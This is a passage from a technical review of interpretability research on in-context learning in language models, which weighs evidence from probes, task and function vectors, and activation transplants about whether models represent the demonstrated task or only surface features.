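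The effects on the answer only weakly support this, because demonstrations produce larger effects overall. In Llama-3.2-3B, inserting an instruction head in the demonstration setting raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.29 percentage points, which is 21% of the increase from demonstration heads in that setting. Inserting a demonstration head in the instruction setting raised it by 0.18 points, which is 50% of the increase from instruction heads. Across the four main models, these shares were 16–25% for instruction heads and 28–50% for demonstration heads, so the asymmetry reverses when the effects are measured as shares.

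A probe that transfers from demonstrations to instructions could still be using a surface feature. An instruction to translate into Spanish contains the word "Spanish", and the activations it produces may resemble those for Spanish words. The queries can also reveal the task, so the instruction test works best on tasks that share their inputs and outputs.

### New label words

Classification tasks allow a more controlled change, because a researcher can replace the labels without changing anything else. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) gave models demonstrations that labelled pairs of sentences "true" or "false", depending on whether the first sentence implied the second, and then replaced those labels with others, such as "cat" and "dog". Their probes predicted the answer to each query rather than the task shown in the prompt,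 but the logic of the test is the same.

Researchers trained a probe for each of the 28 layers of Gemma-7B on prompts with the labels "true" and "false" and tested it on prompts with other labels. The probes transferred well in layers 15 to 20 but did no better than guessing in the last eight layers.

Despite this failure, the final-layer activation must have contained the answer, because the model's output depends on that activation alone and was right about 76% of the time on this dataset with "cat" and "dog" as labels. The form of the answer must have depended on the label words, as one would expect from activations that are about to produce either "true" or "cat".

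Tao and colleagues found similar boundaries by transplanting activations. They ran Gemma-7B on one prompt with the labels "true" and "false" and on another with "cat" and "dog", choosing queries with opposite answers. They then copied the last token's activation from the first run into the second. If the first answer was "true", a successful transplant would make the second run produce "cat" instead of "dog". In layers 18 to 20, this happened at least 70% of the time for nearly all the label sets. Transplants at earlier layers had little effect, and those at later layers increasingly made the model write "true" itself. Three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern at different depths.

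The transplanted activation may have carried only information about the sentences, from which the later layers recomputed the answer. To test this, the researchers took activations from prompts where the same sentences and labels demonstrated another task, such as telling government documents from fiction. The model gave the other task's answer when the activations came from about the same layers as before, although less consistently. The later layers were therefore probably not computing the answer from the sentences alone.

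Those prompts would almost suit a probe for task identity, since the tasks share sentences and labels. But Tao and colleagues had to add an instruction naming the task to get adequate accuracy, and a probe could decode the task from that instruction. With a model that can do the tasks without the instruction, a researcher could train the probe on "true" and "false" and test it on "cat" and "dog" to rule out the label words as an explanation for the probe's accuracy. The middle layers would be the natural ones to probe.

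### Rules for sight and hearing

Brain researchers have run the same kind of test across the senses. In *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025) studied a network in the frontal and parietal cortex that is active in many demanding tasks. They scanned 32 people who either watched four lines and picked the shortest or heard four tones and picked the highest. One of two rules determined which button stood for each position in the sequence, and the same two rules applied to both lines and tones.

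| Trained on | Tested on visual rules (%) | Tested on auditory rules (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual rules | 58.4 | 48.4 |
| Auditory rules | 51.1 | 57.4 |

Chance was 50%, so the classifiers could identify the rule within each sense but not across them. The Bayes factors for transfer were 0.16 and 0.11, so the data were roughly six and nine times more likely if there was no transfer. The analysis could detect transfer, since finger responses decoded from the motor cortex generalised between the two senses. The two classifiers shared 33.4% of the voxels in their top 10% by contribution, compared with 26.9% by chance. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the network uses overlapping resources for both senses but represents the rules in separate codes.

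This conclusion may be right, but the evidence doesn't rule out a weak shared code. Some accuracies were as low as 58%, and the formula above implies that a signal half as strong in the other sense would give only about 54%. The Bayes factors aren't evidence against small effects either, because the researchers excluded small effects from the alternative hypothesis. They also checked AUROC to allow for shifted activity, and from visual to auditory it was 0.55, with a Bayes factor of 0.42. They count this as evidence against transfer, but it is inconclusive by their own threshold of one third.

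The classifiers may also have partly decoded the cues that announced the rules. People saw symbols before the lines and heard spoken words before the tones, with two cues per rule in each sense. A classifier trained on one set of cues did not reliably identify the rules when tested on the other set, though this check had only half as much training data. Decoding the cues would make classifiers fail across the senses even if the rule were encoded the same way in both. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain everything, because the cues came a couple of seconds before the activity they analysed.

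### Transfer without a shared code

Successful transfer doesn't prove that two conditions share a code. Earlier research had established that the primary visual cortex codes a pattern's position differently depending on its orientation. Yet in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* (Soto and Narasiwodeyar, 2023), a classifier trained to decode position at one orientation still worked at others. This is probably because each voxel combines many neurons, so different neurons can respond at each orientation and still add up to the same total.

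This problem is less severe in language models because a researcher can read every dimension of their activations. It can return when an analysis sums the outputs of several components. Suppose one attention head represents antonyms only in open-ended prompts, another does so only in multiple-choice prompts, and both write to the same direction. The sum of their outputs will look independent of format even though neither head is.

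Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend a second test, for whether accuracy falls when the context changes. They consider a mostly shared code likely only if accuracy in the new context is above chance and not significantly lower than in the original one. With thousands of prompts, though, even a tiny fall will be statistically significant, so for language models the size of the fall matters more than its significance. Falls from 95% to 93% and from 95% to 60% could both be significant, but the first suggests much more sharing than the second.

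Even perfect transfer between formats can't rule out that a probe relies on a surface feature both formats share. A probe that detects country names will identify capital prompts whether they use arrows, colons or multiple choice. Running the text-only classifiers on the same transfer tests helps to reveal this. If a word-count classifier trained on arrow prompts does as well on multiple choice as the probe does, the probe's transfer is no evidence that it uses the relation. A word-count classifier won't transfer from English to French, so that test needs a baseline text classifier that works in both languages.

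An even better test uses a format in which the rival explanation predicts the wrong answer. In the earlier first-word and last-word prompts, the same word appeared immediately before and after the arrow only in the last-word task. If the demonstrations are written as "lamp ← lamp, river, spoon", the words match only in the first-word task. The final line must keep its original order because the model has to read the list before it can answer, and mixing the two orders may make the task harder. If the model can still do the task, a probe trained on the original layout that relies on the match should score well below 50% on the new one, while a probe that detects the task itself should stay above 50%.

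## Checking whether the model uses what was decoded

A probe that works in every format still shows only that the activations contain information about the task, and the model may not use that information. Researchers test for use by changing an activation and seeing whether the answer changes. With a task vector $v$ they overwrite an activation $h$ in another prompt, and with a function vector they add to it:

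$$h \leftarrow v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h \leftarrow h + s\,v$$

Here $s$ sets the strength of the addition. If adding a vector from capital prompts makes the model complete "Peru →" with "Lima", the vector contains something that affects the answer, but it could still be a surface feature. A vector that only made city names more likely might also produce "Lima", because Lima is the city most closely associated with Peru.

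### Injection results from 2023

The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues recovered most of the models' few-shot accuracy on prompts without demonstrations. The same study also tried a harder case, in which the prompt demonstrated one task and the researchers overwrote the activation at the final arrow with the vector for another:

| Demonstrated task | Injected task | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection (%) | Accuracy on the injected task (%) |
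| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next letter | Upper case | 92 | 77 |
| Last word of a list | First word of a list | 95 | 78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96 | 95 |

The model mostly did the injected task, although every demonstration in the prompt showed the other one. For two of the pairs, the form of the output could explain this. A vector that made words ending in "-ing" more likely would turn "go" into "going", and one that made capital letters more likely would turn "a" into "A". The list tasks are better evidence because both take a list and return one of its words. A vector that only made the list's words more likely couldn't switch the model from the last word to the first.

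Todd and colleagues added function vectors to two kinds of prompt, one with no demonstrations and one with demonstrations whose outputs they had shuffled. These are averages over six tasks, counting only queries that the model gets right with ten intact demonstrations:

| Model | Prompt | Without the vector (%) | With the vector (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | No demonstrations | 5.5 | 57.5 |
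| GPT-J | Shuffled outputs | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | No demonstrations | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled outputs | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The column without the vector shows roughly how much surface features improve accuracy. Shuffled demonstrations still show the output words and the layout, and GPT-J was right 39.1% of the time with them, compared with 5.5% without demonstrations. A vector that carried only those features could therefore account for much of the improvement on prompts without demonstrations. It could less easily account for the improvement on shuffled prompts, which already contain those features.

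Function vectors can work without the layout of the original prompts. On 20 other templates without demonstrations, they raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced an antonym 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it. The effect still depends partly on format, since the multiple-choice vectors promoted an opening bracket. Nadaf found that success also depends heavily on the task when activations are moved between templates. Several models reached perfect accuracy on the tasks that function vectors steer well, but five of six models scored zero at every layer on reversing a word or flipping a sentiment.

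*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it. That combination would probably include the demonstrations' output words.

### Whether a function vector is a list of output words

To test this possibility, Todd and colleagues first passed each function vector through the step that normally turns the model's last activation into word probabilities. For most tasks, the most probable words were among the task's outputs. The capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the plural vector gave "cards" and "stocks". But the antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the French vector gave mostly fragments.

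They then asked whether the words alone were enough to rebuild a working vector. Let $D(v)$ be the word distribution that a vector $v$ gives, and let $Q_k$ be the function vector's distribution restricted to its $k$ most probable words. They searched for a new vector whose distribution matched $Q_k$ as closely as possible, where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch:

$$\hat{v}_k = \arg\min_v \,\mathrm{CE}\big(Q_k,\, D(v)\big)$$

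The match was almost perfect for the top 100 words. They added each rebuilt vector to prompts without demonstrations, just as they had added the original:

| Task | Function vector (%) | Rebuilt from the top 100 words (%) | Rebuilt from all 50,000 words (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalise | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
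| Present to past | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain information beyond their most probable output words. The table supports this for antonyms, capitalisation and French. For capital cities, however, a vector that matched the original only on a list of 100 words still achieved 58.1% accuracy, about 70% of the original's. A researcher who had studied only that task could reasonably have concluded that the function vector mostly encoded a list of cities.

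The last column is less informative than it looks. A GPT-J activation has 4,096 numbers, so 50,000 probabilities largely determine which vector produced them, and matching them closely comes near to copying the function vector itself. The test also reads a vector from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer. A middle-layer signal for "the answer is French" might not raise the probability of any French word when read this way, even if later layers could turn it into a French word. The low scores therefore rule out a list of words encoded as the last layer would encode them, but not information about the kind of output.

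Another experiment in the same study gets around this by using tasks that share their outputs. Given a list of countries, one task is to copy the first country, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the three function vectors to make one for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last country:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

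Both copying tasks produce country names, so any signal for country names should cancel in the subtraction. With the combined vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten demonstrations. A model pushed only towards capitals may simply give the nearest country's capital, so it would help to know how often the first-capital vector alone produces the same answer. The method failed on other tasks, with an accuracy of 7% for antonyms of the last word and 6% for French translations of it.

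### One query, two answers

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses tasks that amount to the first-word and last-word design with two-word lists. Each demonstration has three arbitrary words separated by carets. Under one rule the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp^river^lamp", and under the other it repeats the second, as in "lamp^river^river". The query stops after the second caret.

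Given only the query, Gemma 2 2B followed the first rule 1% of the time and the second 8%. Wessel then copied the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads from ten-shot prompts into the run on the bare query, which raised the accuracies to 56% and 73%. The query was the same in both cases, so the copied outputs must have determined which of its two words the model chose. Copying the outputs of heads outside this set gave less than 1% accuracy on the first rule.

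The ten-shot prompts ended in the same query as the target prompt, so the copied outputs could have contained the answer. Wessel also took activations from prompts with the same rule but entirely different words. This test used only the heads that seem to carry the rule, and the target prompt had one demonstration. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 83% on the first rule, the same as with matching words, compared with 60% for the target prompt alone. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, different words gave only 69% and 52% of the improvement that matching words gave, so part of the effect in those models came from the particular words.

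Function vectors, which average over many prompts, had an even larger effect. Added to the bare query at 25 times their normal size, they raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 86% on the first rule and from 11% to 89% on the second. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy on the first rule was 0.5%, so the length of the added vector can't explain the improvement.

Words, label vocabulary and format can't explain these results either, but distance from the answer still can, as in the earlier list tasks. The first word is always four tokens before the answer, and the second is always two tokens before it.

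### Replacing every demonstration at once

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that they could decode a task from an activation but could not switch the model to another task by replacing that activation. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five-shot prompts for eight tasks, including writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters and doubling a number. Their probe computed the average activation for each task and assigned a prompt to the task with the nearest average. At the last token of the last demonstration, the probe was 100% accurate from layer 4 onwards. But when they replaced that token's activation with the average from another task, at any of the 28 layers, the model never switched to that task.

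Replacing the activations at all the demonstration tokens together worked for some pairs of tasks. At layer 8, activations from the uppercase task made the model write "CAT" instead of "cat cat" in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the output tokens gave 94%, and replacing only the input tokens gave 0%. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs, though their table of individual pairs averages about 12%. Only seven pairs reached 50%. They conclude that the model stores the task as an output template spread over all the demonstrations, and that a single position can't carry it.

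The 100% probe accuracy is weak evidence about the task. The last token of a demonstration is part of its answer, so the probe read activations at "CAT" for one task, a digit for another and "positive" for a third. It was already 75% accurate after the first layer. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests the test used only 24 prompts, three per task.

Cheng and Zhang don't describe a held-out set for the probe, so memorisation could have raised its accuracy. However, accuracy at the first token of the query was 12.5% after the first layer, exactly chance for eight tasks, which suggests that this didn't happen. Testing the probe on new prompts still wouldn't have removed the advantage of reading the answers.

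Cheng and Zhang's experiment is too narrow to show that a single position can't carry the task. They tested the last demonstration token, the separator and the first query token, but not the final token before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues' injections worked and Li and colleagues found almost all the transferable activations. Replacing one token of the fifth demonstration also leaves four demonstrations of the original task intact, so it would be surprising if the model switched tasks. Cheng and Zhang suggest that function vectors work because averaging over prompts gathers the distributed information. But their own single-position vectors were also averages, and a task vector needs only one prompt.

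Success with all the positions isn't surprising either, because replacing the activations at every output token at layer 8 comes close to swapping in another task's demonstrations partway through the network. The new activations contain everything about the other task's answers, including that they are in uppercase. Some of the high scores may have an even simpler cause, which is that the model repeats its input. Activations from the uppercase task "transferred" to the number-doubling task 100% of the time, but converting a number to uppercase leaves it unchanged, so repeating the input would always be scored as correct.

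The study counts a transfer when the model's answer is correct for the source task, and the evidence for templates depends on this definition. In one test, the source task was to write a word in capitals and the target task was to do the same and add a full stop. Transfer was 0%, which Cheng and Zhang take as evidence against an abstract representation of the task. But transfer would also be 0% if the transplanted activations carried only the abstract operation "write in capitals". The model would still write "CAT.", with the full stop its own prompt requires, and the study would not count that as a transfer. The same problem affects the 0% transfer between giving a word's length as "5" and giving it as "five".

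The sentiment task has the reverse problem. Activations from prompts labelled "positive" and "negative" transferred to prompts labelled "good" and "bad" in 100% of trials, which Cheng and Zhang take as a sign that the template is independent of the labels. But by their definition of transfer, the model must have written "positive" or "negative" in a prompt that used neither word, which would mean the activations carried the label words with them.

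### A vector that passed the usual checks

A 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-3B shows that injecting a vector can raise accuracy even when the vector encodes the wrong task. Each task was to move a month forward by $k$ months, so a shift of 3 turns February into May. The researchers used Todd and colleagues' method to extract function vectors for all twelve shifts from prompts whose input months came from six different sets.

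The vectors passed the usual checks. The model could do the tasks from the demonstrations. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98. Injecting the vectors raised overall accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from 8% to 26%.

The researchers then looked at the months the model was producing. With vectors from the smaller sets, it usually gave a month next to the one in the query, whatever the shift. They measured this with a margin. If $n_{\text{shift}}$ of $n$ answers are the correctly shifted month and $n_{\text{next}}$ are a neighbour of the query month, the margin is

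$$M = \frac{n_{\text{shift}} - n_{\text{next}}}{n}$$

A margin of +1 means the vector always produces the right shift, and −1 means it always produces a neighbour. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the right answer is the query month itself or one of its neighbours, and averaged over the other nine:

| Months used as inputs | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift (%) | Margin |
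| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54 | −0.94 |

Such vectors could triple the accuracy by working only for a few easy shifts. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, the average accuracy would be 3/12, or 25%.

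The model itself was doing the task. Its few-shot accuracy was higher with the smaller sets than with all twelve months, and it was just as high on query months absent from the demonstrations. The vector did not capture whatever the model was using. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength tested gave the bad vectors a positive margin.

The researchers blame the small number of distinct months. That may be right, but all four of the smaller sets were also runs of consecutive months. A prompt full of neighbouring months might itself encourage a vector for "a nearby month", and a scattered set such as January, April, June and November would test this. The result also depends on how the vectors are extracted, since Hendel and colleagues' method gave negative margins even with all twelve months. The experiment covers one model and one family of tasks. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues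 (2025) point out in *Steering off Course* that earlier work on steering also mostly reported results for a few models.

### When decoding and performance go together

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that decoding can indicate what the model uses, although the results discussed so far suggested otherwise. The cleanest result comes from a small transformer trained on regression problems. Each problem had 16 input variables, of which only four mattered, and the task was defined by which four. The inputs and outputs had the same distributions in all four tasks, so the tasks differed only in how the outputs depended on the inputs.

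Han and colleagues replaced the model's activations on one task with the average activations for another. Partway through training, one task's activations had separated, while those for the other three still formed a single cluster. Swaps within the cluster hardly mattered, but swaps between the separated task and the cluster sharply increased the model's errors. By the end of training, all four tasks had separated, and every swap increased errors. In this model, the tasks that could be told apart by their activations were the ones the model treated differently.

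They then tested language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, on two sets of tasks. In one, the model had to pick out the first word of a given type from a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other, it had to combine two five-digit binary numbers with an operator such as AND or XOR. Each set had six tasks with similar inputs, plus a null task with random answers. To measure decodability, they took the activation at the token just before the answer, found its ten nearest neighbours among the other prompts' activations, and checked whether the most common task among those neighbours was the prompt's actual task.

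The model generally did better on tasks that were easier to decode, and interventions had more effect on those tasks. Overwriting activations with the task's average raised accuracy by up to about 14% for well-separated tasks such as AND and OR, but by only about 2% for tasks that overlapped with the null task, such as XOR and XNOR.

Similar inputs don't guarantee similar outputs, and for the binary tasks the outputs give a lot away. If the input digits are random, the share of ones in the answers is:

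| Operators | Share of ones |
| --- | --- |
| AND, NOR | 25% |
| XOR, XNOR, null task | 50% |
| OR, NAND | 75% |

XOR and XNOR, the two operators that overlapped with the null task, are the two whose answers contain as many ones as random answers do. Four demonstrations have 20 output digits, and a rule that only counted the ones among them would identify the task about 36% of the time. The measured decodability was 43%, with chance at 14%. XOR and XNOR could be hard to decode because of their digits and hard for the model to perform because they are rarer in ordinary text. Decodability and task accuracy would then correlate without either causing the other.

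This explanation fits the word tasks less well. Prepositions are a small, distinctive set of words, so a classifier that relied on output words should easily identify the preposition task. Yet that task was one of those that overlapped with the null task.

Han and colleagues also changed decodability and accuracy by training some of the model's layers on the tasks, or by prompting:

| Change to the model | Word tasks: decodability (%) | Word tasks: accuracy (%) | Binary tasks: decodability (%) | Binary tasks: accuracy (%) |
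| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68 | 25.5 | 43 | 26.2 |
| First ten layers trained | 95 | 69.4 | 85 | 90.2 |
| Last ten layers trained | 68 | 33.9 | 43 | 66.3 |
| Prompting | 97 | 34.4 | 90 | 57.2 |

Training the first ten layers greatly increased both measures, as expected if these layers identify the task and later ones carry it out. In the other rows, the two measures diverge. Prompting made the word tasks almost perfectly decodable, but the model still got only about a third of the answers right. Training the last ten layers more than doubled accuracy on the binary tasks but could not change decodability, which was measured in earlier layers. The model seems to benefit from identifying the task, but it also has to be able to carry it out.

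### Controls for a transplant

Transplanting activations from another prompt can change the model's answer without transferring the task, so researchers need to compare the result with control transplants. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses two controls that address surface features. One transplants activations from a prompt with the same answer that needs a different computation. The other uses a prompt that needs the same computation as the target but is worded differently.

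The second control changed the conclusion for one attention head in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing a set of five heads led by this one damaged the model's clock arithmetic, and information about the computation could be decoded from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. As the control, moving in an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying something about the prompt in general, but without the control the increase would have looked like evidence of a task representation.

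Quirke's prompts state the computation instead of demonstrating it, but the same controls apply to few-shot tasks. For example, a function vector for capitals needs a companion with the same inputs and the same kind of output, such as a vector for naming a country's largest city. For Peru both tasks give "Lima", so the query should be a country such as Australia, Turkey or Brazil, where the answers differ. If the capital vector produces "Canberra" and the largest-city vector produces "Sydney", the vectors carry more than a preference for cities. If both produce "Sydney", they probably don't. The margin from the month experiment works here too, with the largest city as the rival answer.

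The effect of a transplant also depends on which components supply the vector. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that attend mainly to the demonstrated labels from heads that attend mainly to the query and help choose the right label. Transplanting a vector from the first kind could switch a model's answers from "cat" and "dog" to "positive" and "negative" without improving its ability to tell which sentences are positive.

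With these controls, an intervention provides evidence, which no probe can, that later layers can turn the transplanted activation into a particular answer. It doesn't establish that they use the same information the probe found. Overwriting an activation replaces all of its thousands of dimensions, and the probe may depend on a few that have no effect on the answer. A closer test would change the activation only along the directions the probe uses. Even then, as Quirke notes, an edit can work through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts. A drop in task performance after removing the information from the activations on an intact few-shot prompt is better evidence that the model normally uses it.

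A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it may have used the wrong position, layer or method. On prompts without demonstrations, adding the average of the whole last-token activation raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to only 9.5%, while adding the function vector raised it to 57.5%. The result also depends on the prompt that receives the vector. In one of Quirke's tests, a function vector raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.
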